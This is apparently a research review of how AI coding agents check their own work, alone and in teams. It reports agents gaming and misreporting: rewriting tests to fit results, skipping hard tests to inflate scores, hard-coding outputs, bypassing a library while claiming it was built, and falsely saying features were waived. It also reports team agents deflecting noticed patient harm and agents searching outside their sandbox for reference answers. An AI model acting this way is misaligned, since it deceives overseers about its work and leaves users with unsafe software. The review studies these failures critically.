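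The team's programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the runs and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did each of these less often than the single agent. Agents that saw harm sometimes ignored it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or said another agent should deal with it.

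The single agent's programs caught 24.1 points more sepsis cases on average. When the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, so these behaviors account for 84% of it. Most of the drop came when they added attempted fixes to the statistical model, though how much each behavior seems to explain depends on the order in which they added them. The researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them at random, so the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the difference.

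They did assign the team's structure at random. In the most informative variant, the manager made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program's safety and could edit any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole team before dividing the work. The second task in the table was to build a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation.

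| Setup | Sepsis: change in safety score | News: change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with both lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

All figures are percentage points relative to the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The sepsis figure for the group chat and the news figure for the safety lead were not statistically significant. Naming a lead brought the team level with the single agent on sepsis but had almost no effect by itself on news. Testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the gap on news, and that share was not significant either. In a third set of experiments, on writing consulting proposals, teams of Opus 4.1 agents with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a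 single agent.

Two alternatives did not reliably close the gap on sepsis. In the first, the researchers told all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix problems in any module. Because every coder had the same instruction, each could apparently leave the work to the others. In the second, reviewers had to consider the safety of the whole program before approving each piece.

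This complicates Cursor's remedy. Planners can make sure that each task they write has a worker, but nobody takes on a task they leave out. Here the manager assigned all eight modules, but nobody checked how the modules worked together.

### Why hard tasks get left

Agents may leave a hard task alone because a failure would be visible, because no agent owns it, or because the model can't do it. Lin's February post adds another possibility, that agents avoid large changes because these conflict with other agents' edits.

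The compiler's missing 16-bit code is the clearest case of inability. The agents tried to write it, but their code, though correct, was far too big, and Carlini mostly failed to get past such limits himself. You couldn't tell from the finished compiler whether the agents had failed at the hard part or avoided it, since GCC does the job either way. On the sepsis task, inability can't explain much, because the same models did better when working alone. Cursor's case is harder to judge. Its agents built a browser once they had planners, but the planners also split hard problems into smaller ones, so a worker may never have faced the tasks that the earlier agents avoided.

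The sepsis result is the best evidence that ownership matters, but Carlini's agents also had no leader and still took on the Linux kernel. I expect the difference comes from the tests.

Once the easy tests pass, an agent looking for the next obvious problem has to take a hard one. But a browser always has room for another small improvement, so Cursor's agents never ran out of safe work. Cursor's lone lead agent was responsible for everything and still planned too little, so ownership wasn't enough. Nor is it enough to tell a team which member is most capable, since *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that self-organizing teams given this information still did worse than their best member.

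Fear of visible failure has the least direct support, since none of the three projects varied how visible failures were. Lin's July post describes agents that wouldn't touch core code even when it needed to change, a habit he thinks they learned from projects with people in the loop. Cursor responded by letting agents break things on purpose if they left a comment explaining why. But wanting to avoid damage to shared code is a different motive from fear of failing in public.

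Agents may also prefer work that offers a higher reward or takes less time. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three agents divide up three compulsory steps, each with a stated reward and time cost. The agents only had to claim the steps, so their ability to do them didn't matter. When two of the steps had very low rewards, the agents held back in the hope that others would take them, and all three runs failed. This was a tiny test, and the prompt had told the agents to seek rewards. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) similarly reports that models working without a team chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious than when it was creative.

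Agents can waste a lot of effort by colliding, even if none of them avoids any work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 coding subtasks, each with its own test. With subtasks assigned in advance, the typical team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When agents claimed their own subtasks, the typical team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed, and the median number of failed tests along the way rose from 4 to 19. Agents overwrote one another's files and started on functions before the code they depended on existed. The one advantage of letting agents choose was that faster agents could pick up work from slower ones.

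An experiment to separate these explanations could start by giving each subtask of a project to a single agent several times, to measure how often the model can do it. A team would then choose freely from the same subtasks. If the team ignores one that a single agent completes nine times out of ten, inability isn't the reason. The researchers could then change one condition at a time:

- give each agent its own copy of the code, which should help if agents fear collisions;
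- hide failed attempts from the other agents and the judge, which should help if they fear visible failure;
- name one agent as responsible for the subtask, which should help if the trouble is that nobody owns it.

The subtasks would have to stay the same size, because Cursor's planners changed both the size of the tasks and who was responsible for them.

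## Why agents submitted 249 wrong finite element programs

An agent that has to write a single function from a detailed description has little to plan and no easier task to pick instead, but it can still check its work badly. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined 249 wrong programs that agents had tested and submitted.

Finite element programs predict how an object bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into a mesh of small pieces, writing approximate equations for each piece, and solving them together. If one term in those equations is wrong, the program can usually still solve them, so it returns smooth, believable results that don't match how the object would really behave.

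### The tasks and the two harnesses

The study's 17 tasks include making a mesh for a disc, stretching a metal bar until it deforms permanently, compressing a rubber-like solid, and simulating a vibrating three-dimensional structure. Some tasks differ only in how many helper functions the researchers supplied. For each task, the model received the function's name and inputs and a long description of the physics, the numerical method and the expected output. The researchers graded each program by running it on a fixed set of inputs. Every result had to match that of their own reference program within a set tolerance.

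Fifteen models first attempted each task five times, writing the program in a single response without running it. Six of them then attempted the same tasks as agents, five times per task in each of two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which the researchers built for the study, lets the agent run Python code and submit, but accepts a submission only if the agent's latest run finished without an error. OpenHands, an open-source harness, adds persistent files, a web browser and planning tools, and lets the agent finish whenever it chooses.

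Running and revising the code usually helped. Claude Opus 5 wrote a correct program in 78.8% of its single responses and 85.9% of its SimpleAgent trials, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate doubled from 32.9% to 65.9%. But results sometimes got worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved one version of the vibration task in all five single responses but in none of its five OpenHands trials.

Across both harnesses the agents made 1,020 attempts. In 94 of them the agent submitted nothing, nearly always because it had used up its token budget. That leaves 926 submissions, of which 677 were correct and 249, or 27%, were wrong.

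### Six kinds of bad checking

All 249 wrong submissions came from agents that had done some checking. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the faults in that checking into six categories, and one submission can fall into several.

| Fault in the agent's checking | Submissions | Share of 249 | Agreement between judges (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 182 | 73.1% | 0.612 |
| Generic consistency checks | 175 | 70.3% | 0.665 |
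| Error shared by test and program | 71 | 28.5% | 0.731 |
| Test changed to fit the result | 30 | 12.0% | 0.718 |
| Code changed after its last test | 15 | 6.0% | 0.880 |
| Ineffective assertions | 11 | 4.4% | 0.551 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests of its vibration program are an example of inadequate coverage. Coverage here means the range of shapes, loads, materials and outputs that the tests try, not the share of requirements that have a check. The agent tested the program only on a unit cube aligned with the axes. The program passed those tests but failed on the benchmark's distorted mesh. The code that adjusts for an element's shape does very little on a perfect cube, so tests on one can miss a mistake there.

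On the same task, GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, relied on generic consistency checks. It confirmed that its stiffness matrix, the table of numbers relating forces to movements, was symmetric. It also checked how the object responded to being moved as a whole, and one geometric quantity for a unit cube. It treated these results as confirmation that the method was right, but the program failed on the distorted mesh. Many wrong programs also have these properties. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and easier version of the benchmark, includes a deliberately wrong beam program that swaps the beam's stiffness in its two bending directions. Its matrix is still symmetric, and all its answers are correct for a beam with a square cross-section.

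These two faults often went together. Both appeared in 137 submissions, and at least one appeared in 220 of the 249.

An assertion is the line in a test that compares a result with its expected value. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote one that allowed an error larger than the movement it was supposed to measure, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. The program Luna submitted failed all six of the benchmark's checks. Such loose assertions were rare, which fits research on ordinary software. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared about 180,000 test files written by agents with about 25,000 written by people, and classed 85.4% of the agents' assertions and 88.1% of the people's as strong. However, it classified assertions by their form and did not assess whether the expected values were right.

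Even a strict test will miss an error in the program if its expected value contains the same error. In a task about how metal hardens as it deforms, Kimi K3 misread one of the material's parameters and used the same misreading to calculate the results its tests should expect. The program passed all of Kimi K3's tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

On a related task, Kimi K3 started with the correct expected stress in its tests, but its program computed a different value. The agent left the program unchanged and replaced the expected value with a calculation that reproduced the program's answer. The tests then passed, but the program failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

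The remaining fault, and the simplest, is submitting an untested version of a program. GPT-5.6 Luna had a program that passed its tests, then changed how the program tracked permanent deformation and submitted the new version without testing it. That version reported a negative total, which is physically impossible. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in SimpleAgent, because its rule requires only that the latest run end without an error. The agent can therefore run one version and submit another. A harness could prevent this by running the agent's tests on the submitted file.

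### Three judges and an adjudicator

Hamdi and colleagues defined the categories by reading more than 20 failed runs, then revised the definitions after trials with language models as judges. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 then independently labelled all 249 cases. Each judge was given the task, the record of the run, the submitted program, the reference program and the benchmark's verdict.

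The three judges chose the same set of labels in 104 cases. GPT-6 Astra adjudicated the other 145. It read the judges' labels and reasons without their names and was instructed to reassess the evidence instead of following the majority.

The κ column in the table measures how far the three judges agreed beyond chance, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was highest on whether the agent had changed the code after its last test, which is plain from the record. It was lowest on ineffective assertions, where judges have to decide how loose an assertion must be to count as ineffective. The adjudicator tended to add labels. For example, the label for errors shared by test and program appeared in 23.4% of the judges' individual verdicts but 28.5% of the final ones. A different panel could easily change the shares of the larger categories by several percentage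 points.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious limitation. The judges knew that every program was wrong and could see which inputs it failed on. Once you know that a program fails on a distorted mesh, tests on a cube look inadequate. The judges labelled no correct submissions, and agents may have tested many of those only on a cube too. So 73.1% is the share of wrong programs with narrow tests, and it doesn't measure how much narrow testing raises the chance of a wrong program.

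### How much of this was gaming

Misread parameters and narrow tests look like mistakes, but changing a test to fit the result looks most like gaming. Agents did this in 12% of the wrong submissions. Kimi K3 did it in 10 of its 37 wrong submissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did it in none of its 26.

An agent can change its own test in good faith. Agents have reason to doubt their tests, which often rejected correct code in the Reflexion experiments, and Kimi K3 may have honestly concluded that its expected stress was wrong. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on agents that design computer chips, describes an agent that repairs its own test until the work passes as an especially dangerous case. It adds that updating a faulty test can be legitimate, but needs separate review because it changes the specification. The study of the 249 programs covers only failures, so it can't show how often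 agents were right to change a test.

SimpleAgent gives agents a motive to weaken their tests because it blocks submission if a test failed in the latest run. OpenHands has no such rule. If the rule caused the behavior, it should have been more common in SimpleAgent, but the shares were almost equal, at 17 of 146 wrong submissions in SimpleAgent and 13 of 103 in OpenHands. This is weak evidence because the harnesses differ in many other ways, but it suggests that most of these agents misjudged the disagreement rather than deliberately avoiding it.

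The researchers saw clearer evidence of cheating while preparing the study. In preliminary runs, agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, so the researchers moved OpenHands into an isolated container. The container still had internet access, and agents later downloaded material from the benchmark's public site, which held the earlier set of tasks. They may have been looking for answers or just for worked examples.

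### Good builders can be poor testers

Hamdi and colleagues also measured test writing separately. All 15 models wrote tests for the 17 tasks, again in a single response. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program the researchers had assigned to it.

The model that wrote correct programs most often was far from the best at writing tests. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs 87.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra wrote correct programs 82.4% of the time, and 82.6% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third in testing, at 74.3%, although barely half of its programs were correct. On the earlier, easier tasks, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues had found that the top three models in testing scored within about two points of one another.

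The thin-plate bending tasks show the gap most clearly. When the researchers supplied all or some of the helper functions, Fable wrote a correct plate program in all ten trials, but none of the tests it wrote for those tasks succeeded. Most other models also scored at or near zero on the plate tests, while Astra scored between 65% and 75%. Without the three plate tasks, Fable would still be 24 points behind Astra, so they don't explain the whole difference.

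With only 17 tasks, though, the averages depend heavily on the requested tests and planted faults. Fable scored 0% on one version of the three-dimensional vibration task and 100% on the other, even though the function does the same job in both.

The test-writing score also doesn't measure whether a model can decide what to check. The researchers gave each model the names and descriptions of the tests, so it only had to turn them into working code, which Luna did well. As an agent, Luna also had to decide what to check, and the judges found inadequate coverage in 59 of its 68 wrong submissions. A company choosing a model as a verifier would learn little from such a score about whether the model will think of testing the distorted mesh.

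### A coder that cannot submit

Because of these failures, Hamdi and colleagues tried splitting SimpleAgent into two agents, a coder and a tester. Both receive the task description, and each has its own conversation. The coder writes the program and can run it up to three times before it must give a version to the tester. The tester gets a compiled file that it can run, but it can't read the source code. It writes tests from the description, keeps them from one version to the next, and can add, rewrite or remove them. It sends the coder written comments and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester can submit the program, and only when it has at least one test and all its tests pass.

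Separate research supports hiding the source code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write short programs. They kept wrong programs whose faults were fairly hard to expose, then asked the model that had written each one to write tests for it. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation as the program, and 25% when it wrote them in a new session with only the task description. A fault counted as caught only if the test failed on the wrong program and passed on a correct one.

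A new session didn't help much if it included the code. Adding the code to the description lowered the catch rate by 13 percentage points on average, to nearly the same level as showing the code alone. The models apparently inferred what the program should do from the code. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behavior less than the other tests did, yet they caught more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues think this is because their assertions were better, since a test written with the code in view may reach the fault but expect the wrong answer. Even the tests written from the description alone missed three-quarters of the faults, so tests written in a new session can still repeat a misreading or omit a case.

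In one finite element run, the separate tester found errors that the coder's own check could not. Fable, the coder, wrote a program for a rubber-like solid, and its results matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one calculation, and the failures fell to 4. Astra then found that when it shifted the whole boundary by the same amount, a point inside the solid moved to the wrong place. Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative. Fable's third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, and the benchmark.

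To measure consistency, the researchers estimated how often three attempts at a task would all succeed. If c of the five trials were correct, the estimate for that task is

three-in-three rate = ways to choose 3 from c ÷ ways to choose 3 from 5

Five correct trials give 100%, four give 40%, three give 10%, and fewer give zero. The study averages this over the 17 tasks.

The three-in-three rate was 88.8% with Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester, and 84.7% with the roles reversed. The best single agent in either harness, Opus 5 in OpenHands, reached 78.8%. In single responses, Astra had scored 68.8% and Fable 79.4%.

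The separate tester may not explain Astra's 20-point gain, because Astra couldn't run any code in its single responses. The researchers never ran Astra or Fable alone in SimpleAgent, so they don't know how much each would have gained just from running and revising its program. For the models they did run that way, the change ranged from a loss of about 2 points for GLM-5.2 to a gain of 39 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with Opus 5 gaining 11. The pair also combined two different models, kept a set of tests from version to version, and had a submission rule that stopped the coder from making untested changes at the end. Any of these could have helped without a separate tester.

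The finite element result can't show how much separating the roles contributed. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of research on tests written by models, recommends comparing several roles with one agent that has the same budget and sees everything. Hamdi and colleagues themselves call for a similar comparison. Other evidence does support separation, since Sion and April found that a verifier in a fresh context caught more seeded faults than the builder's own tests.

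All 170 paired runs ended with a submission that the tester had approved, but 16 of these programs were wrong. Fifteen of the 16 came from two tasks, one on the formulas for a type of plate element and the other on plate bending with no helper functions. On these two tasks, Astra was right in 3 of 10 single responses and in 4 of 10 runs with Fable testing. Fable was right in 2 of 10 single responses and in 1 of 10 runs with Astra testing. The improvement from adding a tester therefore came from tasks that the coder could already solve at least some of the time, not from those where it rarely knew the right method.

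On the plate-element task, both testers approved a wrong program in four runs out of five. Yet both models had scored 100% on the same task in the separate test-writing exercise, where the researchers had described the tests to write. The faulty programs in the exercise may have been easier to catch than the coders' real mistakes, and the models may have written the right tests because they were told what to test.

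### Asking for more tests

Telling an agent to write more tests may not help if its tests miss so much. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 5,000 runs on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. It first looked at how six models from late 2025 behaved when the prompt only suggested testing edge cases. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and wrote a new test file for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote one for 97.6%.

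Success rates can differ between models for many reasons, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the model the same. They told two models that could have tested more to write at least one new test file, and told two models that tested often to write none.

| Model | Instruction | Issues solved, before → after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
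| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant. For Kimi, leaving out new test files halved the amount of text the model had to process. But Chen and colleagues say their results don't establish that the agents are equally effective either way, because the plausible effect for Kimi ranges from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Both models that were told to stop writing tests solved fewer issues. Among the issues where DeepSeek stopped, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed before. That subset isn't a random sample, and each prompt had only one run per issue, so the loss doesn't establish an effect, but it is a reason to repeat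 the experiment with more runs.

The instruction also didn't stop agents from checking their work. They could still run a project's existing tests or try out a line of code without saving it in a file. And the test files that agents wrote were often not strictly tests. On the issues it solved with new test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 5 assertions and 20 lines that printed a value. A printed value can't fail the way an assertion can, so the agent that wrote the code and the check also has to decide whether the result looks right.

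*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports a more favorable result, a correlation of 0.50 between how much effort agents put into validation and how many issues they solved. But this compares different agents, and a more capable agent may both check more and solve more without the checking being the cause.

Agents in the two settings also have different things to check their work against. A SWE-bench agent works in a project with years of code and tests by other people, so it has an outside standard even if it writes no new test files. The finite element agents had only the task description, so a better check had to come from trying a new situation or working out the expected answer in another way.

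Writing more tests doesn't ensure either of these. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that scores tests partly on whether they catch broken code, stronger models wrote fewer and more precise tests. Konstantinou and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests when it saw only the task descriptions. When it saw the code and was told to question and revise its own tests, it wrote 7,789, but they caught fewer faults.

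## Whole programs built with and without supplied tests

The finite element agents wrote one function at a time. A whole program has far more behavior to check, and whoever requests it can supply the tests or let the agent write them. Experiments from 2026 show agents delivering the wrong thing in both cases.

### Ten Linux utilities written from their manuals

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents write new versions of ten standard Linux command-line programs. The smallest, such as `cat`, which prints files, came to about 400 lines of code. The largest were `less`, which displays text a page at a time (about 19,600 lines), and `make`, which builds software by following a file of rules (about 14,400). The main agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness Claude Code, gave smaller models simple jobs such as fetching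 a manual page.

The agents used each program's published manual as the specification and were not allowed to read the original source code or run the installed copy. The person supervising them could try an input on the original program when the manual and available tests left a question open. The model may have seen these programs' source code in training, though Shafique and colleagues saw no noticeable similarity between the old code and the new.

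The work went through five stages. Before coding began, one agent turned the manual into a checklist of features, wrote tests from the checklist, and added public tests where they existed. Another wrote a design, which a critic reviewed. The builder then took the checklist one item at a time and kept revising until all the tests passed. Next, a separate agent with a fresh context audited the program against the manual and could accept it, send it back, or refer an ambiguity to the supervisor. A final agent looked for security faults.

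### A version of make that passed every test

The new `make` passed all the agent-written tests and went through more than 20 rounds of auditing against the manual, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program.

Shafique and colleagues used the program to try to build the Linux kernel in minimal, default and full configurations, along with 17 other pieces of software, including the database PostgreSQL, the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. The builds exposed several missing or incomplete features that the tests had not detected. Implementing and debugging these took about another week. The researchers consider a successful build of real software much stronger evidence than passing tests derived from the same manual as the program.

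Their account of `less` shows how a test can pass when a feature is missing. The new version accepted and stored eleven command-line options but never used them. In some cases a test checked only that the program accepted an option, so it passed even though the option did nothing. The problem went undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Coverage looked fine because the options had tests, but those tests were very weak. The design listed incremental scrolling as necessary for several of the options, but the builder never wrote it. Agents also reported half-finished features as complete and skipped others, falsely claiming that someone had waived them.

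The audits missed real faults and reported false ones. In `grep`, which searches text, four audits, the agents' tests and the original project's test suite all failed to catch a missing option. Another audit of `grep` reported a bug that didn't exist. The builder changed the code to fix it, and the change was reversed after the next audit checked it against the manual.

Shafique and colleagues suggest separately reviewing the tests to distinguish those that check an option's effect from those that check only whether the program accepts it. Such a review would probably have flagged the eleven options in `less`. It is less clear that it would have saved the week spent on `make`, because strong tests for each listed feature can still leave untested the ways real build files combine them.

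The researchers fed random input to the agents' repaired programs and the human-written originals, then counted distinct bugs that caused a crash or a hang. They found 5 in the agents' programs and 19 in the originals. But this test measures how a program handles bad input, and a missing feature can improve the score. The original version of the shell `dash` crashed on an obscure nested command, while the agents' version reports a syntax error because it doesn't support that construct. Similarly, the agents' file-transfer program avoided one crash by never setting a character encoding, so it silently drops accented letters typed at its prompt.

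### How often self-written tests mislead

Ten programs, each built once, can't show how common this is. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample, in which ten coding agents extended features of real projects in successive stages, 263 stages per agent, and hidden tests graded every stage. The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, only slightly more than the 50.4% for all stages. When an agent's last test failed, the work still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time.

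Earlier mistakes explain a good part of this. The agents' passing self-tests were wrong about the new stage 28.7% of the time when the previous stage had passed, and 75.5% of the time when it had failed. The rate was higher after a failure because agents tested the new feature and rarely went back to the old one.

Wang and colleagues also had language models label whether an agent's checks tested every acceptance criterion in the specification. Work checked against only some of the criteria passed the hidden tests 42.1% of the time. Work checked against all of them passed more often, at 54.9%, but still failed almost half the time.

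Wang and colleagues checked whether the hidden tests demanded things that nobody had asked for. They took 60 stages in which the agent had checked every criterion, its own tests had passed, no earlier failure was involved, and the program still failed the hidden tests. For each stage, they identified the first expectation that the program failed to meet. The specifications stated it outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and in the remaining 14 it followed from the code the agent started with.

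Agents can write strong tests for a program that already works. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports that test suites written by Claude caught 75% of seeded faults, compared with 65% for Cursor, 55% for Codex and 57% for people. But a test can score well on this measure by recording what the working program does, and an agent building something new has no working program to record.

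### The same request under three sets of instructions

Supplying the tests is the obvious remedy, and *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied what happens when agents have them. The agents had to take a React data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's set of interface components, and rebuild it for Angular, another web framework. They had to deliver it as a library that other developers could use in their own applications. Unlike the agents in the Linux study, they could read the original's source code, which served as the specification.

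The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, clicking, dragging and typing as a user would. The original passes all of them. The tests need a demo, a small application that shows the table on a page, because a library displays nothing by itself. An agent therefore has to write a demo as well as the library to use the tests.

Ma and colleagues compared three conditions, which they call c0, c3 and c9:

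- In c0 the agent has no access to the tests. Its instructions tell it to build and test its components and to stop when it believes the work is complete and correct.
- In c3 the agent can run the tests as often as it likes. It sees each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. The instructions call the tests "a development aid, not as the goal". The agent also gets the original's demo pages.
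- In c9 the agent has the same tests and demo pages, but the instructions drop that warning and some advice on how to work. They tell the agent to verify its work with the tests, and to stop when the tests pass and it has covered what the task requires.

Everything else stayed the same, including the software environment, the version of the harness (GitHub's Copilot CLI) and the exact text of the task description. The description specified standalone, reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos". Two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each did the task three times per condition, for a total of 18 runs.

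### Did the demo use the library?

A test that operates the demo can pass whether the demo calls the library or contains its own copy of the same logic. Ma and colleagues therefore audited the code for four parts of the table that have to keep state: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a part as bypassed if the library implemented it but the demo used its own version, and as missing if the library had no working implementation.

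They then confirmed the audit by replacing the library code for each part with code that does nothing and rerunning the tests. Disabling any of the 12 bypassed parts made no difference to the tests, while disabling each of three parts that the demos did use made tests fail. For example, all 29 resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 run with bypassed resizing. The same change cut passes from 29 to 17 in a Claude run whose demo did use the library.

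| Agent and condition | Tests passed in each run, of 222 | Parts bypassed, of 12 | Parts missing, of 12 | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, c0 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, c3 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, c9 | 222, 222, 222 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, c0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, c3 | 221, 222, 161 | 6 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
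| GPT-5.5, c9 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 | 7 | 3 of 3 |

(The 12 parts are the four audited parts in each of three runs.)

Without the supplied tests, agents wrote real but unfinished libraries, with 33 to 74 of the tested behaviors missing or wrong. They had checked their work with unit tests, which run pieces of code without operating the table in a browser, so they missed most of what happens when somebody drags a column edge. One Claude agent considered testing in a browser but decided its unit tests covered the logic, and its library failed 33 of the 222 tests.

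With the tests, scores were nearly perfect, but 20 of the 48 audited parts were bypassed or missing. One GPT-5.5 agent in c9 wrote the entire table as a single 1,758-line file with no library, and its final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the features it had implemented. Another agent wrote partway through that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

The score of 161 comes from a GPT-5.5 agent that had access to the tests but never ran them. It wrote a library but no demo, and its result looks like those in c0. GPT-5.5 bypassed or left out parts of the library in all five of its runs that used the tests, and Claude did so in two of six.

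### Two requirements and a check for one of them

The zeros for c0 partly result from the audit method. Ma and colleagues wrote the demos for those runs themselves and connected them to each agent's library, so the agents had no chance to bypass their own work. They also marked one Claude library clean on keyboard navigation although it had no arrow-key navigation of its own. But the method can't explain why all six c0 libraries contained working code for selection, sorting and resizing while two of the three GPT-5.5 libraries in c9 contained none.

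Other parts of the comparison are less certain. Agents in c3 and c9 also received the original's demo pages, which may have encouraged them to think in terms of demos. The warning in c3 clearly wasn't enough for GPT-5.5. It may have helped Claude, which got three perfect scores with the library in use, but c9 changed several instructions at once and there were only three runs of each kind.

Claude's c3 runs also show that supplied tests don't always ruin the library. All three libraries matched the original on every test, which no c0 library did. But none of Claude's six runs with the supplied tests included its own unit tests or the file needed to publish the library as a package, while every Claude run without the supplied tests included both.

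The request had at least two requirements. The table had to behave like the original, and other developers had to be able to reuse it. The supplied tests checked behavior well but didn't check reuse at all. The agents' own unit tests did at least use the library, but they checked behavior poorly.

Ma and colleagues see signs of both gaming and incompetence. Some agents wrote openly about aiming at the tests, which suggests it was deliberate. Others described a complete library in their final message when the code contained none, and the researchers think these agents may not have noticed it was missing.

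An application by another author that imports the library and has no table logic of its own would be a better check than more browser tests. Those would not have exposed the problem, since a demo that contains all the right behavior can pass any number of them. The researchers wrote such applications as demos for c0, but they needed a separate one for each run, at 1,240 to 3,392 lines, because every agent had designed its library's interface differently. Specifying the whole interface in the request would make such a check much less work. The Linux kernel worked so well as a test of `make` partly because its build files already existed and call `make` in a fixed way.

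### When the agent can add tests

Supplied tests can also fail as a check if the agent can add to them. In *My AI Hacked Its Reward System*, a developer describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to build a C compiler using open-source tests and tests of its own. The prompt defined success as the share of all tests that passed.

The first day went well, but then the agent began marking hard tests "skip" and writing new ones that it could pass. It reached 341 of 348, or 98%, and called this an excellent result. With seven failures left, the score is

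score = 1 − 7 ÷ total number of tests

so growing the suite to 700 tests would have raised it to 99% without a single repair. When the developer pointed this out, the agent agreed that it had gamed the score, stopped adding tests and fixed the bugs. Its admission isn't good evidence of a motive, since it came in answer to a leading question. Before that, the agent had said it was adding tests to cover more of the language, which was also true.

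The developer had meant to forbid changes to the tests, but another model, Gemini, reasonably advised against it because some tests would turn out to be wrong. Scoring the supplied tests separately from the agent's own would have fixed the problem with the ratio while still letting the agent write new ones.

### Better tests and hidden tests

People often respond to these problems by saying that the tests should have been better or that the agent should never have seen them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied both ideas on 30 programs, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification and a set of visible tests for each program, and most of these tests check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows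 and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test runs one query that does all three. *SpecBench* compares the two pass rates using the same evaluation gap as Sion and April.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the model. The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. At the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program:

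increase in gap ≈ 27 points × log₁₀(new length ÷ old length)

Doubling a program's length therefore adds about 8 points to the gap. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. This trend describes the bad runs rather than the typical one, and length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), since some long programs have parts that hardly interact. The models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger models had smaller gaps, so the gaps for current models are probably smaller.

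Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap, but most of the problems they found in the programs weren't deliberate. In a typical case, an agent wrote separate code for each database feature. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had added.

Deliberate exploits were rare, but one was extreme. An agent running GPT-5.2-Codex, asked to write a C compiler, compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its submission looked up each program and returned the stored output, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The selection rule contributed to this result as much as the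 agent did, because the harness kept whichever candidate scored highest on the visible tests and so discarded the real compiler.

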